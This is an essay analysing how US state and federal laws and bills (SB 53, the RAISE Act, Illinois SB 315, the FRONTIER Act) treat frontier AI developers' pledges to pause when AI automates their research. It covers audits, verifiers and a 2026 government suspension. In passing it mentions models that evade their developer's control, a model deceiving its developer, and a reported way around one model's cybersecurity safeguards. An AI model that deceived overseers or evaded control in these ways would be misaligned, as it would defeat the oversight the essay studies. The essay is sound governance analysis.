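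The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also asked for a right to cure, which legislators left out. It would have given companies at least 60 days to fix a violation without a penalty. The groups argued that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. That objection is reasonable for paperwork errors, but a right to cure could also have let a company train for two months past the point at which it had pledged to pause, then stop and pay no fine.

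### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties that matter for a pause pledge apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, together with their affiliates.

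The revenue test leaves a gap because a well-funded laboratory could build models purely to speed up its own research, sell nothing, and not have to publish a framework. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a New York bill from October 2026 that would instead cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, partly to include companies without public products.

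A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying mitigations based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
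- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- securing the weights of unreleased models
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens
- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

The list does not include a duty to pause. It also sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects, so the company chooses its own thresholds. The company must describe its approach to third-party assessment but does not have to hire an assessor.

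The law's section on frameworks requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The section on penalties lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation from failure to publish it.

Under California's SB 53, a company that discloses its intentions and then ignores them has broken the law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* therefore understates the law when it concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". But the analysis is right that no independent auditor has to verify compliance.

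A company must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If a change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It needs no one's approval, the law sets no standard for the justification, and the same rule applies whether the change weakens or strengthens the framework. The 30 days appear to run from the date of the change, so a weaker version could take effect before the public sees it.

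SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts a statement that is both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still break it. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception.

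AI research automation happens inside companies, often with models the public has never used, so the provisions on internal use matter more here than those on product releases. A large developer must publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, only when it makes a model available to outsiders. For internal use, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The office must review developers' reports of safety incidents, but the statute doesn't require it to review these summaries.

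Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap, because a model that doubles the speed of research would not by itself count as a critical safety incident. The definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer has 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

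Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer could plausibly argue that the exact research speed at which it would pause is a trade secret.

The whistleblower chapter is the most promising source of evidence. A developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act. Ignoring the framework is a violation, so the protection covers employees who report a broken pause pledge. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous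 internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

However, the term "covered employee" includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that research has doubled in speed may have no such role. The protections SB 53 itself creates may not apply to that engineer, though it preserves their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

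Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law does not give the Attorney General the power to order a pause.

### What New York does differently

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required an annual independent compliance audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

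Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended act on 27 March 2026. It drops the audit and takes most of its text from California's law.

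The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* therefore has the same size thresholds, ten subjects, adherence duty, 30-day rule on changes and ban on false statements, including its exception, as California's law. It applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, which is closer to California's abandoned draft than to its final law. The table shows the larger differences.

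| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Rulemaking | Narrow; recognising equivalent federal rules on incident reports | Rules to implement the act, with possible extra reporting and publication duties |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
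| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

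The most important difference is the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). A new research centre at Binghamton University will work with it to review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers. California has no specialist body to do this. A reviewer who reads every framework is more likely to notice when a company removes a trigger from its framework, though the act gives nobody the power to restore it.

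DIGIT can also adopt regulations to implement the act, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines they would help safety and transparency. On a natural reading, it could require developers to report how much of their AI research their models carry out, or to send it every new version of a framework. It would find it much harder to use this power to set a trigger or order a pause, because the extra duties the act mentions all concern information.

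The disclosure statement is a weaker control than its resemblance to a licence suggests. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. But the act requires the statement to identify only the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, though the office can ask for more. As the act stands, a developer must file again when that information changes materially, but not when it deletes a pause pledge from its framework. The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day.

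New York has tighter reporting deadlines. The 72 hours to report an incident begin when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's guidance also makes internal-use summaries due 30 days after the end of each quarter.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the New York act has no equivalent to California's whistleblower protections. This gap may matter more for a pause pledge than New York's higher penalties, because the evidence of a breach would mostly be in the company's private records.

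### Whether research automation counts as a catastrophic risk

Both laws require frameworks to deal with catastrophic risk, which both define as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

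Research automation isn't on that list. Suppose a company hands all its research to AI systems and its progress triples, with no deaths or damage. This would meet the definition only if someone could show a foreseeable path from faster research to one incident of the right kind and size.

OpenAI's framework describes part of a path from faster research to a loss of human control. A company that has published this reasoning would find it awkward to argue in court that the risk was unforeseeable. Perversely, a company that has published nothing on the subject could make that argument more easily.

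The provision on internal use comes closest to covering automated AI research. A company that lets models run its research must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The description could include monitoring and access controls for automated researchers, but the provision does not require the company to decide how much automation or speed would be too much.

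So neither law clearly requires a framework to address research automation specifically. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act 2.0 seem to see a gap too, since their bill would, according to StateScoop, require companies to report each quarter how much of their AI research they have automated, and to report a significant increase in automation capabilities within 72 hours.

### When a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty

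If a company still chooses to put a pause pledge in its framework, the pledge probably becomes enforceable. Both laws require a large developer to comply with its framework, and neither limits that duty to the parts the law required it to write.

A developer might argue that its promise about research speed was never legally part of its framework. Both laws define a framework as a set of protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the developer could say the promise concerned something else. That argument would be hard to win after the developer put the promise in a document about catastrophic risk, but a court would have to decide.

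The adherence duty does not cover promises that a company makes outside its framework. OpenAI said in a company post that it should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until this is safe, but the duty would bind it to that statement only if it added the statement to its framework. The ban on false statements might apply if a company never meant what it promised, but a company that makes a sincere promise and later changes its mind has not obviously said anything false.

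The wording of the frameworks matters just as much. If the three companies' published policies serve as their legal frameworks, OpenAI must halt at its Critical level, though its management decides when a model has reached that level. Google DeepMind has made no promise to halt that a state could enforce. Anthropic must delay in the competitive situations that its Appendix A covers, but where it has promised only to "strongly consider" pausing, it can comply by considering a pause and deciding against it.

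Holding developers to their own published frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. National Law Review advises developers that their public commitments should match their actual testing, approvals and release practices. A cautious lawyer would apply this sound advice by deleting any promise the company might not want to keep. A developer that adds a pause pledge takes on a liability that a rival that makes no such pledge avoids. Supporters could reply that customers and recruits put more trust in a promise with legal backing, but they will do so only if the company can't easily escape it.

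### One pledge in three cases

Suppose a large developer operating in both states publishes a framework that includes the sentence "We pause training if AI doubles our research speed." This trigger is invented, but it is no vaguer than some real ones. In late 2027, the company's records suggest that AI is close to doubling its research speed.

In the simplest case, the speed doubles and the company admits it but keeps training. It has then broken both laws by failing to comply with its own framework. Each state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or up to $2 million in total. Under the current laws, the company could pay and keep training, and neither law specifies whether each further day or training run counts as a new violation. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that RAISE Act 2.0 would settle this question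 for New York with fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation.

A better-advised company amends the pledge before the speed doubles. It changes "doubles" to "quadruples" and, within 30 days, publishes the new text with a justification, perhaps that no competitor has made a similar promise. It has then complied with both laws, so a whistleblower would have no violation to report. If the company waits until the speed has doubled, it may owe a penalty for any training it did before the amendment. But it holds the records, so it will usually know before anyone else that the speed is about to double.

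This is the loophole from the earlier numerical example, in which a breach saved the firm 30 and a rewrite cost it 3. Under the adherence duty, a firm loses more by breaching its framework but little more by rewriting it. Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would protect safety programmes from competitive pressure. Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause less than five months after California enacted the law, which was already in force. SB 53 required Anthropic to explain such a change but could not prevent it.

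In the hardest case, the company keeps the pledge and declares in good faith that the trigger is unmet. A year earlier, 100 researchers completed 50 experiments a month. Now 130 researchers, working with AI, complete 100. Output has doubled, but output per researcher has risen only 54%, from 0.50 to about 0.77 experiments a month. The company reasons that growth from the extra staff shouldn't be attributed to AI, so it keeps training.

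If that reading is honest and reasonable, the company has not broken the ban on false statements. It could still have broken the adherence duty, which has no good-faith exception, but an Attorney General would have to prove that research speed had doubled in the sense the framework intended. The pledge gives no baseline or method of measurement, so a court might well accept the company's reading. If the pledge had read "if we determine that AI has doubled our research speed", the company could argue that it had no duty to pause without such a determination.

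The good-faith exception would not protect managers if internal messages showed that they believed the speed had doubled and chose the second calculation to avoid a pause. But a state would need to see those messages, and the quarterly summaries probably won't contain them.

| What the company does | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the trigger and openly keeps training | Violation; up to $1 million | Violation; up to $1 million, or $3 million if it is not the first |
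| Weakens the pledge before reaching the trigger | No violation if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days | The same, though DIGIT might add reporting duties |
| Declares in good faith, and reasonably, that the trigger is unmet | No false statement; a violation only if the state proves that the trigger was met | The same |

### Who controls the pledge now

The five questions show how far the two laws change a voluntary framework.

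| Question | Answer under both laws |
|---|---|
| Who defines the trigger? | The company, if it chooses to have one |
| Who decides that a model has met it? | The company at first; a court could disagree later if the state sues |
| Who may amend the pledge? | The company, with publication and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later violations in New York |
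| Who can enforce it? | The state's Attorney General |

The last two answers are new, since a voluntary framework had no stated penalty and no outside enforcer. A court can now also review the company's judgment about the trigger, though probably long after the training run has finished. The company keeps almost all its control over what the pledge says and how long it lasts.

Lawmakers could fix the problem of amendments by letting a company strengthen its framework immediately but making it wait, say, six months before a weaker trigger took effect. The state would still not need to know the right threshold. But a company with a badly drawn trigger would be stuck with it for those six months, which is a real drawback given how often early thresholds have proved wrong. The company might respond by not publishing a trigger at all. To prevent that, the law would have to require every large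 developer to have a trigger for research automation, and the state would then need some view of what counts as an adequate one.

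## The case for letting outsiders judge compliance and thresholds

Courts follow an old rule that nobody should judge their own case. A developer judges its own case when it decides whether its models have met its trigger for pausing, since finding that they have could delay its work by months. Several legislators now want to bring in an outsider who loses nothing if the trigger has been met.

The argument holds even if developers are honest. Karnofsky felt pressure at Anthropic to reach convenient findings, though he did not think the company made unreasonable calls. The hypothetical company that measured its research speed per researcher also had a defensible reason to keep training. An outsider might have chosen the same measure, but not to avoid an expensive pause.

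Outside judgment also helps a company that is telling the truth. OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards were good enough, but readers would have had more reason to believe this if it had come from someone with full access and no stake in the release.

Better detection also lets smaller penalties deter breaches. In the earlier numerical example, the penalty had to exceed 600 if outsiders could establish only one breach in twenty. If an auditor could establish nine in ten, a penalty of 34 would be enough.

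### Three jobs for an outsider

Lawmakers use "independent verification" for jobs that differ a great deal:

- In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what its framework says.
- In an adequacy assessment, an outsider judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.
- In a third-party determination, an outsider decides whether the trigger has been met.

The invented pledge "We pause training if AI doubles our research speed" shows how auditing compliance differs from determining whether a threshold has been crossed. A compliance auditor would ask whether the company paused when it should have. That requires some view of whether the speed doubled, so the two tasks overlap. But the pledge is so vague that an auditor, like a court, might well accept the company's reading. The auditor also judges after the event, and that judgment does not start a pause.

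Someone assessing adequacy would criticise the pledge itself. They might recommend a baseline, a method of measurement or a lower threshold. The company would still apply the improved trigger to its own models.

With a third-party determination, the outsider would examine the records and decide whether the speed had doubled. If the outsider found that it had, the developer would have to pause even if it disagreed. Of the three arrangements, only this one takes the decision about the trigger away from the developer.

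### Illinois and the yearly compliance audit

California and New York both dropped mandatory audits from their bills, but Illinois kept them. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

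The developer chooses and hires the auditor, who must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The auditor tests whether the developer complies with its own framework. The act also regulates access and record-keeping for the audits, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes. It requires frameworks to cover risks from the internal use of models, which should bring at least some automated research within the audit.

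A summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive them. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and a bad finding provides evidence for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The finding does not oblige the developer to stop anything.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as part of a shift from developers' own documents and self-reported compliance to independent verification. That description is fair for compliance, and independent verification fixes a weakness in the California and New York laws, under which a state might never learn of a breach. If the invented company passed its trigger and kept training, an auditor with access to its records would probably find out.

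The audit would do much less to prevent the other two ways of avoiding a pause. A company that changed "doubles" to "quadruples" early enough would pass, because the auditor compares its conduct with its current framework. A company that sincerely read its vague trigger in its own favour might also pass.

An annual audit is also slow. If research speed doubled just after one audit, the company could make as much progress before the next one as it used to make in two years.

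### California's rules for auditors nobody has to hire

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. The bills regulate potential evaluators and auditors but do not require developers to hire them.

The enacted text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A company that wants such an audit picks its own auditor, subject to rules on conflicts of interest.

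The act gives the auditor no right to see anything in particular, but the auditor must report any material gaps in the evidence or access the company provided. The report also covers the audit's results, possible fixes and, within the audit's scope, whether the company followed its own safety standards.

The auditor gives this report to the company, and the act doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. It also doesn't require the company to fix anything. The act's own sanctions apply to auditors. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General.

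SB 813 comes closer to being adequate. The enacted version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Each organization will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but not on the developers it has examined. The act expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit.

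Earlier versions of SB 813 gave companies a stronger reason to volunteer. The first would have given a company whose model was certified by an approved private body a defence against lawsuits over harm the model caused. The next version reduced this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut. The certifying body could also withdraw its certificate from a model that fell short. Under the final act, a court may treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

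Legislators also dropped a plan for the state to write the standards itself. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version in which a new state commission would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and separate "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. Auditors could then have measured a developer against state standards, not just its own promises.

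The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The Chamber argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that registering auditors without them would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that business would not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could provide the same confidence in AI.

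The Chamber's objection is stronger for some of the three jobs than for others. An auditor can check whether a company kept a clearly written promise without any industry standard, because the promise is the standard. But to judge whether a framework is adequate, or whether research speed has doubled, the auditor needs a separate standard.

### The FRONTIER Act's two outsiders

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make outside review a national requirement. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Their June draft had one licensed verifier check both legal compliance and adequacy, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill splits the work between a compliance auditor and a verifier.

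The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a yearly compliance audit from large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also hire a verifier. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill targets only a "handful of companies". Like California's revenue test, the bill's tests don't cover a laboratory that sells nothing.

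The developer chooses its compliance auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the job, though the developer may insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. The auditor reports to the developer on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, and describes any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to federal officials and any state attorneys general who have opted in.

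A developer that breaks its framework could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. The US Attorney General could also seek an injunction, so a court could apparently order a company to honour a pause pledge. But the bill, like the state laws, lets the company amend its framework and publish a justification within 30 days.

The bill would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including for the thresholds that developers use to identify dangerous capabilities. The Under Secretary could plausibly require every threshold to have a baseline and a method of measurement. It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could require a threshold for research automation, because those thresholds concern catastrophic risk.

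A very large developer would choose a verifier from those the Under Secretary had licensed, and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The verifier would assess adequacy, covering risks from the developer's internal use of models as well as from public releases.

At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften or delay a bad report before the government saw it. If the verifier concluded that new capabilities had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have to report that within seven days.

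After a bad finding, the developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The verifier then has seven days to give a written opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

The bill penalises a developer that fails to hire a verifier, denies it access or misrepresents its own response, but its list of violations does not include failing to carry out a correction. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", so some corrections might become compulsory later.

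The test of adequacy is also hard to apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $500 billion in benefits but might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. In a simple expected-value calculation, it passes only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Nobody can currently measure that chance so precisely for automated AI research. A developer could also count the discoveries it expects from faster research among the benefits.

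### How close the bill comes to an outside trigger

In one situation, the FRONTIER Act's verifier would make a judgment similar to deciding whether a trigger had been met. If the verifier found that inadequate safeguards on a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order.

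The bill still falls short of having an outsider determine whether AI research has been automated. The Secretary makes the final decision, and the verifier's referrals depend on catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as the state laws do. Full research automation would therefore not be enough for a referral. The verifier would also have to show that a catastrophic incident of the required kind was foreseeable and impending.

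Anthropic has proposed a bill with a similar limit. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, independent evaluators working under the Commerce Department would decide whether conditions warranted halting a model. But those conditions also depend on an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in losses, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. So one developer already supports the idea that outsiders can make this kind of finding, though not for research automation.

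The table shows who would do each job for a developer large enough for every duty to apply.

| Instrument | Checks compliance with the framework | Judges whether the framework is adequate | Decides whether a research-automation trigger has been met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | A registered auditor, if the developer hires one | A designated verifier, if the developer hires one | The developer |
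| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | An outside auditor, every year | A licensed verifier, at least every six months | The developer |

The White House accord would not change the last column. Its outside auditors assess whether a company's internal controls and detection systems work, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers, but they can only comment.

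### Trahan's rewrite

The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no further action by early September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for the committee stage to happen in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, for new language on containing AI systems.

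In November, Trahan began rewriting the bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. The rewrite would also leave stricter state laws in place, whereas the original would override state audit rules such as those in Illinois.

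Trahan published a section-by-section outline of her bill on 19 November. The text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, another House Democrat, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Either bill may have better prospects in the Congress that starts in January, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but its sponsor would have to introduce it afresh.

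An "audit requirement for recursive self-improvement" could mean any of the three jobs. In the weakest version, an auditor would confirm that a company's disclosures about automated research were accurate. The company would still decide what level of automation called for a pause, but outsiders would at least have figures they could trust. In the strongest version, the auditor would decide whether the company had passed a level set by law. Nothing reported so far suggests that the rewrite would give auditors that power.

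Other proposals also begin with disclosure. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework in October that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. Disclosure is a sensible first step because outsiders cannot apply a trigger to figures they have not seen.

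### How thorough an audit can be

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, published a general design called *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its auditors would assess both compliance and adequacy by verifying developers' claims about safety and security and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. They would need deep, secure access to information that companies do not publish.

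AVERI grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. The scale is useful because two audits with the same name can justify very different amounts of trust.

Assessing research automation would probably require an audit near the top of that scale, because the company holds almost all the evidence and has a strong reason to present it favourably, and the answer could change within weeks. An auditor who visits once a year and reads what the company provides could easily miss the change.

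Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, makes a related criticism of the FRONTIER Act, arguing that its oversight begins too late unless developers keep records as events happen and the verification is truly independent. These records matter especially for a trigger based on speed, because an auditor cannot establish that the pace of research has doubled if nobody recorded the earlier pace.

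### Whether audits change anything without remedies

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

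Supporters can reply that an auditor doesn't need to impose the remedy. A financial auditor cannot make a company change its strategy, but lenders, investors and regulators act on the auditor's opinion. An AI auditor's report could likewise give an attorney general grounds for a case, warn customers, or show legislators that a voluntary promise had failed.

This reply works well for compliance audits where the law already makes a developer follow its framework, because the penalty exists and the auditor supplies the evidence for it. It works less well for judging whether the framework is adequate. If a verifier concluded that a framework was too weak and the developer carried on regardless, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would mainly produce a public disagreement, unless the risk was imminent or later rules made the correction compulsory.

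The comparison with finance also has a weakness. Lenders read audited accounts because they could lose money if the accounts are wrong, and they can refuse to lend. Most of the people whom runaway AI research might harm are not the developer's customers, so they have no payments to withhold. Customers might even prefer the company whose research is moving fastest.

Bogen's objection therefore seems right about adequacy assessments but only partly right about compliance audits. A fairly modest remedy could be a law requiring a developer either to make a verifier's correction by a deadline or to persuade a public official that it was unnecessary.

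### What a law would have to specify

A law could let an outside verifier, rather than the developer, decide whether the trigger has been met. A hypothetical clause might read, "If the verifier finds that AI has doubled a developer's research speed, the developer must pause training within seven days." To make such a clause work, legislators would have to settle several matters that the existing texts leave open.

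A binding rule would have to define the trigger, including whether it counts total output or output per researcher. It would also need a starting date, and a minimum period so that one unusually good month did not force a company to pause. Anthropic's current threshold compares progress partly with what the company would otherwise expect, which would be awkward in a statute because the company would supply the expectation. A fixed baseline from past records would be easier to check, though it would become outdated.

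The law would also have to say who decides and who appoints them. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer picks the outsider. That is riskier when the outsider's decision could stop the developer's work, so a public body might assign verifiers from a licensed list instead.

The verifier would need current evidence, including evidence about models that the company uses only internally. Long before anyone expected the trigger to be met, developers would have to start logging how much of their research AI performs. If they also had to alert the verifier when the speed reached, say, one and a half times the baseline, the verifier would have time to investigate before the speed doubled.

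Some cases will be unclear even with good records, so the law must assign the burden of proof. It could adopt the rule in Anthropic's older policy, which required the company to show that a model was safely below the threshold. Letting the developer continue until the verifier proves that the trigger has been met would reward the developer for keeping poor records.

Legislators would also have to stop the developer from removing the trigger just before the verifier reached a decision. Either law or regulations would have to set the trigger, or the developer would have to get someone else's consent to weaken it.

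Finally, the law would have to specify what a positive finding pauses, which might be training, internal use, new releases or all of them. It would also have to specify who decides when the pause can end. If the developer decided, it would again be judging its own case. The law would also need an appeal process and a rule on whether the pause continues during an appeal. Legislators may be reluctant to let one private company shut down another's work on its own authority. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by having the verifier refer its finding to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an order.

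## The case for a public authority that can order a halt

An outside verifier can find that a company has passed the point at which it pledged to pause, but somebody must then be able to make the company stop. Supporters of a halt authority would give a regulator or a court the power to order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model.

The case for a public authority is that a pause is binding only if someone other than the developer can impose it. Under the adherence duty in California and New York, a company can pay its fine and keep training. A court order is harder to avoid by paying, because a judge can keep raising the penalty for contempt until the company obeys. The company also cannot rewrite the order the week before it takes effect, as it could with its own framework.

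At least one developer accepts part of this argument. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports a June essay in which Dario Amodei argued that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios expected critics to accuse his company of seeking strict rules that would lock in its dominance. That criticism applies more to expensive paperwork than to a halt, which would affect the leading companies first.

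A rule for all developers would also reduce the ground a company loses by pausing, because its rivals would have to pause too, though not necessarily at the same time. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead when it reaches the trigger and stops. Its rival continues for six months, reaches the same trigger and has to stop as well. By then the rival has caught up with the leader but not overtaken it.

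This works only if the same trigger applies to everyone and the law can be enforced against every serious rival. An order against a single company doesn't assure it that its rivals will also stop, and the US government's first known halt of a frontier model was such an order.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, launched days before. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had no easy way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

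The department relied on export-control law, under which giving a foreign national access to a technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards on some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

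The department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Meanwhile, OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

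The episode shows that a government can very quickly stop a leading developer from offering its best product. It is weaker evidence that a government could pause automated research, because the order controlled who could use two finished models, and its reported terms did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Anthropic's research may have slowed when its foreign staff lost access, but that was a side effect.

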